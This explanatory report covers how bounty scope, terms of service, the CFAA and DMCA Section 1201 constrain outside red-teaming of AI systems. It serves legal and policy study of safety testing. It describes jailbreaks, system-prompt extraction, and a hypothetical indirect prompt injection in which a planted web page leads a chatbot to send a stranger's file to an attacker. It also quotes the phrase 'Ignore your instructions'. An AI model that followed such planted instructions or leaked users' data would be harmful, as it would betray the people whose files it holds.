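# How scope limits and legal exposure shape what independent AI evaluators can find

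## Who tests AI systems from outside, and whose permission they need

AI companies test their own systems before and after release. Independent evaluators, who are people or organizations outside the company, also test these systems, with or without an invitation. They include academics, security researchers, specialist nonprofits and government institutes. Much of their work is red teaming, which means acting as an adversary who tries to make the system fail. A red teamer might look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Another method is prompt injection, which means planting text in material the model will read so that it follows the attacker's instructions.

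Outside testers have found flaws in AI systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that British and American government testers identified safety issues before release, which the developers then addressed. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues credit independent red teams with uncovering a wide range of jailbreaks and weaknesses in languages with little training data.

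The system under test usually runs on somebody else's computers. Whether a test breaks anti-hacking law depends on whether the tester had authorization, which is permission from whoever controls a computer system to access it. Companies that invite testing set a scope, which is the systems, flaw types and methods that the program's rules cover. Models with published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are a partial exception because anyone can run a copy on their own machine, though the copy lacks the filters, tools and customers of a commercial product.

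### The evaluators

Most outside evaluators have the same access as any customer, according to Brundage and colleagues. An uninvited researcher opens an account, accepts the terms of service and starts testing. She picks her own questions and needs nobody's approval to publish, but the company has not promised her how it will react.

Bug bounty hunters work under a company's standing invitation to report flaws. A vulnerability disclosure policy publishes the rules for reporting flaws to a company, usually without payment. A bug bounty is a disclosure program that pays for valid reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for both at 264 companies that sell AI products. About 40% ran a bounty and 16% took reports without paying. Another 21 companies offered only a contact address, and the researchers found no reporting channel at 96 (36%).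 Ten of the bounties were private, open only to invited researchers.

Some testers work for a deployer, a company that offers a product built on its own or another company's model. A bank or retailer, for example, can pay a security firm to attack its new chatbot, as companies have long done with their websites. The client can give permission to test its own systems, but not a model that belongs to an upstream provider, the company that supplies it.

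Contracted evaluators have an agreement with the AI developer. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, a small group of organizations that often concentrate on particular risks. Their contracts are almost always confidential and negotiated case by case. As of early 2026, they mostly queried models from outside, as a paying customer would, and rarely had more than a few weeks to do so, sometimes only days. Access has since widened for a few of them. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of the big developers promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. OpenAI signed with four outside assessors that November, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

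In the United States, even government institutes need an invitation to test AI systems. A federal order only asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The American institute, CAISSI (until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, receives. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

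An evaluator can be outside a company and still be under its influence. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets a stricter standard. Under its terms, no frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, no payment should depend on the findings, and the evaluator should keep full editorial control. These terms matter because greater access tends to come with less independence. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Researchers who work uninvited don't depend on the company in this way, but they see only what a customer sees.

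### The layers of one product

Suppose an insurer puts a claims assistant on its website. Customers describe an accident and forward documents by email, and the assistant can approve small payments. The insurer rents the model from an AI company and has built the rest of the system around it.

| Layer | What it is in the insurer's assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that produces the text | The upstream provider |
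| Provider's filters and interface | Checks on inputs and outputs, usage limits, monitoring of accounts | The upstream provider |
| Application | The insurer's instructions to the model, its website code, any filters of its own | The insurer |
| Connected tools and data | The claims database, the mailbox, the payment service | The insurer for its own records, outside companies for the rest |
| Live users | Customers with real claims and private documents | Nobody; the insurer holds their data and owes them duties |

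The live system is the product as real users encounter it, with its current settings, filters, tools and data. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a forged repair invoice containing hidden instructions could make an insurer's AI assistant pay out. The invoice passes through an email host to the insurer's application, then to the model provider and finally to a payment company. Testing the whole path involves all four firms' systems, but the insurer's consent covers only its own. A careless test could also affect a real customer's claim.

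A company can authorize testing only of its own systems, and companies write this limit into their rules. GitHub, the code-hosting company, promises not to take legal action over good-faith research under its bounty, but says it cannot bind third parties or authorize research on other companies' systems. When OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety flaws, it asked for reports on MCP, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, on condition that testers respect third parties' terms of service. A company can also allow testing of one part of its product but not another. HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounty programs, lists "AI Model" separately in its *Asset Types*, so a client can include its application in scope and leave the model out.

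When a company sells a product built on its own model, the top three rows of the table have one owner. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because someone else may still own the connected tools.

Testing one layer of an AI system gives an evaluator limited information about the other layers. A model that refuses a request when a researcher queries it directly may comply inside an application that gives it different instructions, or the application may block what the model would allow. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by a part examined in isolation. They also describe a case in which having permission undermines the test. Some safeguards work across a provider's whole platform, for example by detecting a user who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. An evaluator whom the provider has exempted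 from normal monitoring cannot tell whether such a safeguard works. To find out, she has to behave like an ordinary abuser, which generally means breaking the terms of use.

### What can stop a test

Law, contract and technical controls can each end a test, and a tester who has cleared one of them may still run into another.

The main US law that applies to outside testing is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works, can also apply. Testers are also bound by the terms of service, which they accept when they open an account and which normally include a usage policy listing forbidden uses. Longpre and his co-authors at the Knight First Amendment Institute found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often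 prohibited the research needed to find flaws in their models. A company can respond to a breach by closing the account or suing. It can also use technical controls to stop testing without legal action, by suspending the account or capping queries at a number too low for the experiment to be practical.

Researchers who use the same account for other projects may worry more about losing it than about being sued. Longpre and his co-authors therefore asked companies for two separate promises: not to take legal action over good-faith research (a legal safe harbor), and not to close researchers' accounts over it (a technical safe harbor).

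Testers may also need several kinds of permission from one company. GitHub treats research that follows its bounty policy as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, waives copyright claims for bypassing its technical protections, and separately waives the parts of its site policies that would otherwise forbid the work. Other companies expect testers to ask first, and OpenAI explains in its disclosure policy how to request authorization.

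Most such promises cover only good-faith research, meaning testing done to find or fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm, with results used mainly to improve safety. The definition is less of a problem than who decides whether research meets it. GitHub itself decides whether a violation was accidental or in good faith, and gives weight to whether the researcher contacted it beforehand. Longpre and his co-authors noted that in 2024 Meta and Anthropic likewise kept "final and sole discretion" over the question. A researcher who is unsure whether her work qualifies may not find out until she has finished it.

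### What "out of scope" means

Bounty rules are full of the phrase "out of scope", and companies use it for situations with very different consequences for the tester.

Excluding a type of flaw from a bounty often means only that the company will not pay for reports of it. Google excludes jailbreaks from its AI bounty, but its security managers ask people to keep reporting them through the product's feedback button, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its policy for cataloging security vulnerabilities and encourages people to report them through other channels. Piao and colleagues counted eight vendors that accept reports of AI flaws through such back channels without offering a reward.

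Testing outside a program's scope can also end a researcher's legal protection. Under GitHub's *Scope* page, researchers earn no reward for testing company domains missing from the list, and those domains are "not covered by our legal safe harbor". A researcher who tests one loses GitHub's promise not to pursue her, though she has not necessarily broken a law.

It can also mean that a system should not be tested at all. For example, other companies run some of the sites on GitHub's subdomains, and under GitHub's *Rules of Engagement*, bug bounty hunters should not test those sites.

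HackerOne's *Defining Scope* describes one setting for whether a client accepts reports about an asset and another for whether it pays for them. Neither setting determines a tester's legal position, which depends on the wording of the client's policy.

"Out of scope" can also mean that a flaw belongs to someone else. Under GitHub's *Ineligible submissions*, a bug hunter should report a flaw that originates in an upstream dependency to the people who maintain that software. A type of flaw can also be out of scope for the public while the company pays selected people to look for it. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, but in a private program it offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biological safeguards.

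Most misreadings of the evidence come from confusing research a company won't pay for with research it forbids. Piao and colleagues found 11 mentions of jailbreaking in vendors' policies, only three of which put it in scope. Companies that exclude jailbreaking don't necessarily forbid research on it; Google, for example, excludes it but still wants the reports. The opposite mistake is more dangerous for testers, who may assume that they will only miss out on payment for an out-of-scope target and then find that they have no legal cover either.

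### Blind spots and chance misses

A blind spot is a class of flaw that evaluators don't find because they are not allowed to look for it. A chance miss is a flaw they were allowed to look for but didn't find, because they ran out of time or didn't think of the right attack. Chance misses are common. Brundage and colleagues say red teaming depends on the tester's skill, and they treat the worst failure found in an evaluation as only a lower bound on the worst that could happen.

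If each tester has a one in ten chance of finding a certain flaw, twenty testers working separately have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of all missing it, and fifty have about a 0.5% chance. Real testers copy each other's methods, so the true decline is slower. But if the rules keep every tester away from the layer where the flaw sits, they will all miss it no matter how many take part. Finding it would require a change in the rules or someone willing to break them.

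According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often received only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo argues that testing at that stage could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development, while the model was still inside the company. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is working to become an embedded evaluator, but the logic does not depend on who makes the argument.

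When a company's rules exclude an area, its own staff or a private program may still test it. Outsiders may also be able to find the same flaw elsewhere. A jailbreak that works in the insurer's claims assistant may well work on the same model through the provider's public interface, where a researcher can find it without testing the insurer's system. But a mistake in how the assistant passes instructions to the payment service exists only in the insurer's system. If the insurer forbids outside testing and does none of its own, a thief will probably be the first outsider to find that mistake.

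### What the evidence can show

Statutes and court rulings establish what a prosecutor or a company could argue against a tester, but not how often anyone does. Terms of service and bounty rules likewise show only what a company forbids or pays for on paper. Longpre and his co-authors found that enforcement varied and that companies disclosed little about it.

Counting policies across many companies gives a sense of what is normal, but a company whose policy does not mention AI flaws may still address them. The policy of Cursor, a coding tool, does not mention them, yet Piao and colleagues found that Cursor had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Their count also understates how much testing goes on, because they could not measure private bounties and did not examine red teaming.

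Researchers' testimony is the only direct evidence of a chilling effect (research not done, narrowed or not published for fear of consequences), because only the researchers know which experiments they dropped. But they cannot say what those experiments would have found, and people with a grievance may be more likely to speak up. A case report proves that a certain kind of flaw existed in a certain kind of system. Because case reports cover only flaws that somebody found, even a large collection of them cannot measure the flaws that remain undiscovered.

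Outsiders mostly cannot read access agreements, which would answer many of their questions. A published summary records what the company promised, so readers depend on the evaluators to report what access they received, as far as their contracts allow.

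## US anti-hacking law applied to AI testing

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to get into other people's computers without permission and lets victims sue. Congress passed the first version in 1984. It covered little more than break-ins, but lawmakers and judges have since widened it considerably. The law has no exemption for research, as *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes, so an AI tester has to check whether her experiment meets the elements of each offense.

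### The elements

The US Code lists the statute under the heading *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*. Four of its offenses could apply to someone testing an AI system.

| Provision | What the person does | State of mind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(2)(C) | Accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access | Intentional access | Obtains information |
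| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sends a program, information, code or command | Knowing transmission, intentional damage | Damage |
| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Accesses a computer without authorization | Intentional access, reckless damage | Damage |
| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Accesses a computer without authorization | Intentional access | Damage and loss |

All four apply only to a "protected computer", but courts use that term for anything connected to the internet, which includes every commercial chatbot. Someone exceeds authorized access when they have permission to use part of a system and use it to obtain something they don't have permission to access.

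Access is intentional if it was the person's conscious objective, even if they meant no harm. Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney (2024) conclude in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* that good motives would not protect a researcher who had no permission to access the system.

"Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system, for example by corrupting files or slowing a service. Courts generally don't count the mere disclosure of information as damage. "Loss" means the victim's reasonable costs, such as investigating the incident and repairing the system, plus revenue lost while the service was interrupted.

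A first offense of obtaining information is normally a misdemeanor, with up to one year in prison. It becomes a felony, with up to five years, if the person acted for financial gain or to further another crime, or if the information was worth more than $5,000.

A company that sues under the CFAA usually has to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, a civil requirement covered in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Fifty hours of engineers' time at $100 an hour would be enough. However, the Supreme Court indicated in 2021 that loss means technological harm of the kind hacking causes. A company would probably struggle to count bad publicity from screenshots of its chatbot telling racist jokes.

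### What closes a gate

Before 2021, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a person could exceed authorized access just by breaking a website's written rules. The Supreme Court addressed this in Van Buren v. United States. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police officer, had used his own valid login to look up a license plate in a police database for money. The Court reversed his conviction under the CFAA.

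The majority set out a "gates-up-or-down" test. A person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or an area inside it such as a file, folder or database. If the gate is up, using the system for a forbidden purpose is not a CFAA offense. Van Buren had permission to use the database, so he hadn't exceeded his access, even though he broke his department's rules.

In footnote 8 of *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers close the gate to a computer system or whether limits in contracts and policies do too, as an analysis in Lawfare points out. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* acknowledges that the status of terms of service and cease-and-desist letters is uncertain, but finds that researchers have less to worry about than before, because the Court's reasoning suggests a narrow reading of the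 gate metaphor.

*Sandvig v. Barr* (earlier *Sandvig v. Sessions*) is the closest case to AI bias testing. Researchers including Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove wanted to test employment websites for discrimination by creating fake accounts, which they acknowledged would violate the sites' terms. They sued the government before starting because they feared prosecution. In 2020 a federal district judge in Washington held that violating a website's terms of service does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and dismissed the case as moot because the planned research would not be a crime. Other courts may find the opinion persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

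In hiQ v. LinkedIn, the data company hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and kept doing so after LinkedIn sent a cease-and-desist letter. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, concluded in 2022 that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) probably doesn't apply to pages that anyone can view without logging in, because they have no access restriction to bypass. But the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

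Facebook v. Power Ventures, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016, involved data behind a login. Power ran a site that gathered people's contacts from several social networks, and Facebook users let it into their accounts. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address, and Power switched addresses and continued. The court said that breaking terms of use is not enough for liability on its own, but that continuing after Facebook had explicitly revoked permission was access without authorization, even though the users had consented.

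Most AI testing resembles Power's situation more than hiQ's. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that prominent AI models generally require an account and that their outputs are not publicly visible.

### Who does the accessing when an AI agent acts

The most important recent ruling came from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can search for products and buy them on a user's behalf. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to attach a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

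In March 2026 a district judge relied on Power Ventures to bar Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction on August 4. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, according to Yona's *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*. On those facts, the judges decided that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. In September the court rejected another Amazon bid to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

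The ruling is narrow. The law firm ZwillGen explains that the judges did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. They distinguished Power Ventures and left that precedent in place. The case is still at an early stage.

Under the ruling, a firm that makes a red-teaming tool may escape liability if the tool works through the customer's own browser, but then the researcher who runs the tool is the one who accessed the system. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against Perplexity's users. The judges, however, worried that Amazon's theory could make criminals of people who use agents, so they invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.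 They also noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service.

According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI agent breaks into an outside system without instructions to do so.

### One researcher's test, step by step

Suppose a researcher pays for a chatbot that stores customers' uploaded files and answers questions about them. She first jailbreaks it and gets instructions for making an explosive.

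When a researcher testing an AI system intentionally accesses a protected computer and obtains information, her liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) depends on whether she exceeded her authorized access. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher’s Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, say there is no CFAA violation if she accesses only what is public or what valid credentials issued to her allow. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) says it is "a stretch" to call jailbreaking hacking, because the user doesn't bypass a password or code restriction and only asks a question the model will answer.

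Siva Kumar and colleagues are less sure, because they find two ideas of access in Van Buren. In some passages, a person exceeds her access by entering an area that is closed to her. On that reading, the researcher is safe even if she gets the model to reveal restricted information, because she never goes beyond the chat box. Other passages focus on obtaining information from off-limits areas, by whatever route. If a safety filter can put information off limits, then getting past it could be an offense.

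Attacks on AI models are commonly compared with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form to make a site reveal its records. The legal scholar Orin Kerr considers SQL injection illegal under the CFAA. The comparison is weaker for a simple jailbreak, because the model composes a new answer rather than returning stored records.

Older analyses make the risk look greater than it now is. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo and colleagues, 2018) found it unclear whether the CFAA covered a series of hypothetical attacks on machine learning systems. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney, Schneier and Albert, 2020) warned that testing in breach of a system's terms of service might violate the CFAA, depending on which appeals court's law applied. Van Buren has since removed most of the basis for that warning. A researcher who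 only jailbreaks a model through her own account now faces a fairly weak CFAA claim, since she has also caused no damage and little that would count as loss.

The risk rises when she tries to get another customer's data, for example with a prompt that makes the chatbot show her a file a stranger uploaded. The first reading of Van Buren still protects her, because she hasn't left the chat box. But the stranger's file looks much more like the Court's examples of off-limits files and folders, and a login normally protects it. A judge who rejected the CFAA claim over the jailbreak could easily accept one over the stranger's file.

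The company's costs also become easier to prove, because it would have to investigate the leak and perhaps notify customers. Siva Kumar and colleagues think such costs could support a claim under 1030(a)(5)(C) if the attacker had no authorization at all. Such a claim seems doubtful when nothing was damaged, since the statute requires both damage and loss.

She could also hide her instructions in a web page and wait for another customer's chatbot to read it and send her the file. That customer would then be the one accessing the file, without knowing it. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, argues that such indirect prompt injection may fall outside the CFAA on a strict reading of Van Buren. A prosecutor could reply that the customer was only a conduit for the attacker, but Siva Kumar and colleagues call that a novel theory and doubt a court would accept it. The Perplexity ruling might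 help the defense, because the court treated the person using the assistant as the one who gained access. That case differs, though, because Amazon's shoppers had asked their assistant to shop, while the victim of a prompt injection never asked the chatbot to send the file.

A tester with a valid account might still be liable under section 1030(a)(5)(A) if her prompts damage the system, because that offense doesn't depend on access. Her prompts could cause damage by staying in the chatbot's memory and corrupting its answers to other people, or by making the service unavailable to them. In Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union, an appeals court found that a union had caused damage when its flood of calls and emails reduced a company's ability to use its own phone and email systems.

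A tester can reduce these risks by opening two accounts and attacking one from the other, so that she reads only her own private files. This would reveal a general failure to keep customers' data separate, but it could miss a flaw that appears only with a particular customer's settings or connected tools. To look for such a flaw, she would need cooperation from both the customer and the company.

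Finally, if the company sends a cease-and-desist letter and she continues, she no longer has permission to use any part of the service under Power Ventures. Even a harmless prompt could then be access without authorization, and the offenses in the last two rows of the table could apply if she causes damage. She could argue that Van Buren left open whether a letter can end authorization, but hiQ would not help her much because the chatbot is behind a login. If the company closes her account and she opens another under a different name, her conduct will be similar to Power's when it changed its IP address.

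The riskiest thing a researcher does is keep testing after a company sends her a letter telling her to stop, and that risk has little to do with the flaw she is studying. A company that dislikes a line of research can therefore greatly increase the researcher's legal exposure by sending such a letter, even if her earlier tests broke no law.

She might have a constitutional defense. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that punishing someone under 1030(a)(5)(A) for typing an English sentence such as "Ignore your instructions" could violate the First Amendment. They admit that similar challenges to the CFAA have had little success, and that a court might treat a prompt as a functional command, like computer code, and protect it less than ordinary speech.

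### The Justice Department's charging policy

The Department of Justice announced in May 2022 that federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy's definition of good faith covers only work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", with conditions about avoiding harm and using the results for safety. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy* describes the policy as making official a position the department had long held informally.

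The policy is binding inside the department. Prosecutors must consult its computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge. If that section advises against the charge, prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes get approval, according to Legal News' *Department of Justice announces new policy for charging cases* (2022).

The Justice Department's charging policy does not stop a company from suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The law gives victims their own right to bring a civil case, and the department cannot remove that right by choosing which cases to prosecute. For this reason, JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* concludes that researchers can't rely on the policy as a firm assurance against liability. The department could also withdraw the policy without Congress.

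It is unclear how much AI safety research the policy covers. A prompt that exposes another user's files reveals a security flaw in the ordinary sense. It is harder to describe a model as having a security flaw because it gives worse advice to women or encourages a user to harm himself. Jailbreaks fall somewhere in between, because they defeat a safeguard, but companies such as OpenAI treat them separately from security flaws. Longpre and colleagues adopted the department's definition in their proposal for protecting AI researchers, but had to extend it to cover "research beyond security".

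In practice, the gap may be smaller than the definition suggests. Someone who tests a chatbot for bias through her own account probably isn't violating the CFAA, so she doesn't need a promise not to prosecute. The 2022 announcement also lists conduct that does not justify charges by itself, including creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites and violating access restrictions in terms of service. This list covers much of what the Sandvig researchers wanted to do. The gap matters most for a safety researcher whose access is unauthorized, for example because she keeps testing for harmful output after the company has told her to stop.

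The Justice Department now labels its 2022 policy announcement as archived content that may be outdated, but archiving a press release doesn't repeal the policy. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA and other criminal laws against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. The order doesn't mention good-faith research. It covers only conduct that is already illegal, so it doesn't widen the CFAA. But many researchers now use AI agents to run their tests, and any who illegally accessed or damaged a computer this way would be among those the order prioritizes for prosecution.

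### Accusations and lawsuits so far

At least one leading AI company has described prompting in court as hacking. In February 2024, OpenAI asked a federal court in New York to dismiss copyright infringement claims brought by The New York Times. OpenAI alleged in its filing that the Times had "hacked" ChatGPT by using "deceptive prompts" that violated OpenAI's terms of use. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite this as evidence that companies may treat carefully written prompts as an attack.

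The filing is weaker evidence about the CFAA itself, because OpenAI used the word while defending against a copyright suit, where it did not have to prove unauthorized access or loss. The Times was also gathering evidence for litigation, and a company might react differently to an academic who reports a flaw privately. Still, a researcher has reason to consider the OpenAI lawyers' choice of word when deciding whether to publish an embarrassing jailbreak.

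Legal action against AI researchers appears to be rare. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* reports that people studying generative AI have begun to receive threats like those that security and social media researchers faced earlier. There seems to be no public count of such threats or of lawsuits. When Siva Kumar and colleagues looked in 2024 for a case about an English-language prompt, the closest they found was a dispute about subway tickets.

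The low number suggests that AI companies have not normally sued testers. It is much weaker evidence about whether the tests are legal, because courts have had almost no chance to decide. Companies have easier ways to stop a researcher, such as closing her account, and a threatening letter that works leaves no court record. Some researchers may also have avoided the experiments most likely to provoke a lawsuit, such as those that reach other customers' data. In that case, there would be few lawsuits even if companies were willing to sue.

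Other fields have seen more CFAA claims. Communications of the ACM lists targets including a high school student who used a college course's password to submit a paper to a plagiarism checker, and a mother who lied about her age on MySpace. MBTA v. Anderson began in 2008, when MIT students planned a conference talk on how to ride Boston's subway for free. The transit authority sued under 1030(a)(5)(A), arguing that the talk itself would transmit information that damaged its computers. *CFAA DMCA and Security Research* (2021) records that a court order kept the students from speaking until the conference was over. A judge then said that the authority was probably reading the statute too broadly, but the case settled before any court wrote an opinion that later researchers could rely on.

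## Other laws that reach AI testers

A researcher can stay within the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and still break another law. Her test might involve breaking a digital lock or lying about who she is, or it might produce an image that is illegal to possess. If she works in Britain or elsewhere in Europe, she also has to comply with a different anti-hacking law.

### Copyright law and the 2024 petition

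Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits getting around technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress passed it in 1998 with pirated films and music in mind, but copyright also protects software. The ban can apply even to someone who never makes an illegal copy. It covers decrypting the work, or bypassing, removing or disabling the technology, without the copyright owner's authority. Technology counts as an access control if people ordinarily have to supply something, such as a password or a decryption key, to reach the work.

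The DMCA has permanent exceptions for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions on the advice of the head of the U.S. Copyright Office. One of these covers good-faith security research, but it may not protect someone who bypasses access controls to check a model for racial bias, because people don't usually consider bias a security flaw.

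In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI models. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), his supporters included HackerOne, OpenPolicy, a group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research. They wanted the exemption to cover "trustworthiness" research more generally, including work on discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner stressed the value of this research in letters.

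The opponents were an association of app developers, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners. The disc licensors feared that an exemption for anything containing AI would extend to disc players and televisions. They and the copyright owners also argued that the obstacle for researchers was terms of use, which a copyright exemption couldn't change.

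The Register agreed with that last argument and recommended denying the petition. The Librarian adopted all her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Office called the research valuable and probably not an infringement of copyright, but objected that it "simply is not within the scope of 1201", as the Office's Suzy Wilson put it in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

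### Why the Copyright Office thought Section 1201 was not the obstacle

The Office considered only models that companies run on their own servers, because the petitioners gave no examples of problems with other kinds of models. Researchers had complained about account bans, rate limits and safety filters.

A login is a typical access control, and hacking one could violate Section 1201. But the researchers described opening new accounts after a ban or borrowing a colleague's. Both involve entering a valid password, and most district courts have held that using valid credentials, even without permission, isn't circumvention.

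Rate limits cap the number of queries a user can send in a given time. Users usually handle them with a program that waits a little longer after each error message, and OpenAI's documentation includes instructions for writing one. Some researchers also switch IP addresses. The Office doubted that this was circumvention either, and cited a court that had rejected a Section 1201 claim over blocks on traffic from certain internet providers. But switching IP addresses after a block was part of what made Power Ventures liable under the CFAA.

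Safety filters mattered most to red teamers. The Office reasoned that a filter doesn't lock anything, since an almost endless variety of ordinary prompts gets through without a key. A jailbreak prompt is processed like any other prompt and leaves the filter intact. The Office took a similar view of fine-tuning, or training a model further on new examples. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, but studies had shown that this also happens by accident with harmless data, so the safety training is hard to describe as an effective lock.

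The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Copyright Office must consult, agreed about accounts and rate limits but not about all jailbreaks. Many companies give their models hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and train the models not to reveal them. In NTIA's view, a researcher who uses a jailbreak to extract the prompt has circumvented an access control. Section 1201 fits this case better than an ordinary jailbreak, because the researcher obtains existing text that the company meant to keep from her. NTIA supported an exemption for AI trustworthiness research.

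The Office also looked for evidence that Section 1201 had stopped researchers. One team had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak experiment, partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. Midjourney banned Reid Southen from its image generator after he reported on how it reproduced copyrighted material. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, although Midjourney banned those too. Neither case involved a threat under Section 1201, and the petitioners had no example of a researcher who dropped a project because of the law. Several of the studies they cited had tested ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots without reported trouble.

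The evidence supports the Office's view that account bans were the more immediate problem. It gives weaker support to the idea that Section 1201 deters nobody, because researchers who abandon a project for legal reasons have little reason to publish that they did. NTIA gave weight to academics' statements that the law itself deterred them, apart from the risk of suspension. It also pointed out that breaking a user agreement may carry a lower penalty than violating Section 1201, so the agreement doesn't make the statute irrelevant.

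### What the ruling leaves open

Researchers lost the petition, but the Copyright Office's reading of Section 1201 is still useful to them. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, concluded that a researcher threatened with a Section 1201 suit over jailbreaking, creating new accounts or bypassing rate limits may have grounds to call the threat bogus. But courts don't have to follow the Office's reading, which it based on what it called a thin record.

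The ruling doesn't help a researcher who has to break encryption. Suppose a phone app contains an encrypted speech model, and she decrypts it to check whether it understands some accents worse than others. Decrypting the model clearly circumvents an access control, and her purpose isn't security. Geiger and Chopra warn that Section 1201 probably still prohibits this. She wouldn't have this problem if the developer had published the model's weights, because there would be no access control to circumvent.

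The tenth rulemaking is under way. Petitions were due on August 24, 2026, and on October 28 the U.S. Copyright Office grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Supporters' evidence is due on December 7, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which the Office will reconsider in full. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

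The 2024 recommendation suggests that a new petition for AI research would have to show that Section 1201 itself had obstructed a project. It would also have to address a problem in the petitioners' draft, which required the owner's or operator's authorization for work on somebody else's computer system. That requirement would have excluded the researchers who needed the exemption, because those with authorization don't need one. NTIA proposed removing the requirement. The Register replied that she would have "significant reservations" about allowing circumvention on servers that researchers had no legal right to access, partly because running large AI models is expensive and the costs could threaten free services.

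### Fraud and tests that require a lie

Some tests require researchers to give false information. For example, a researcher may have to apply for jobs under invented names to find out whether a hiring chatbot treats women differently.

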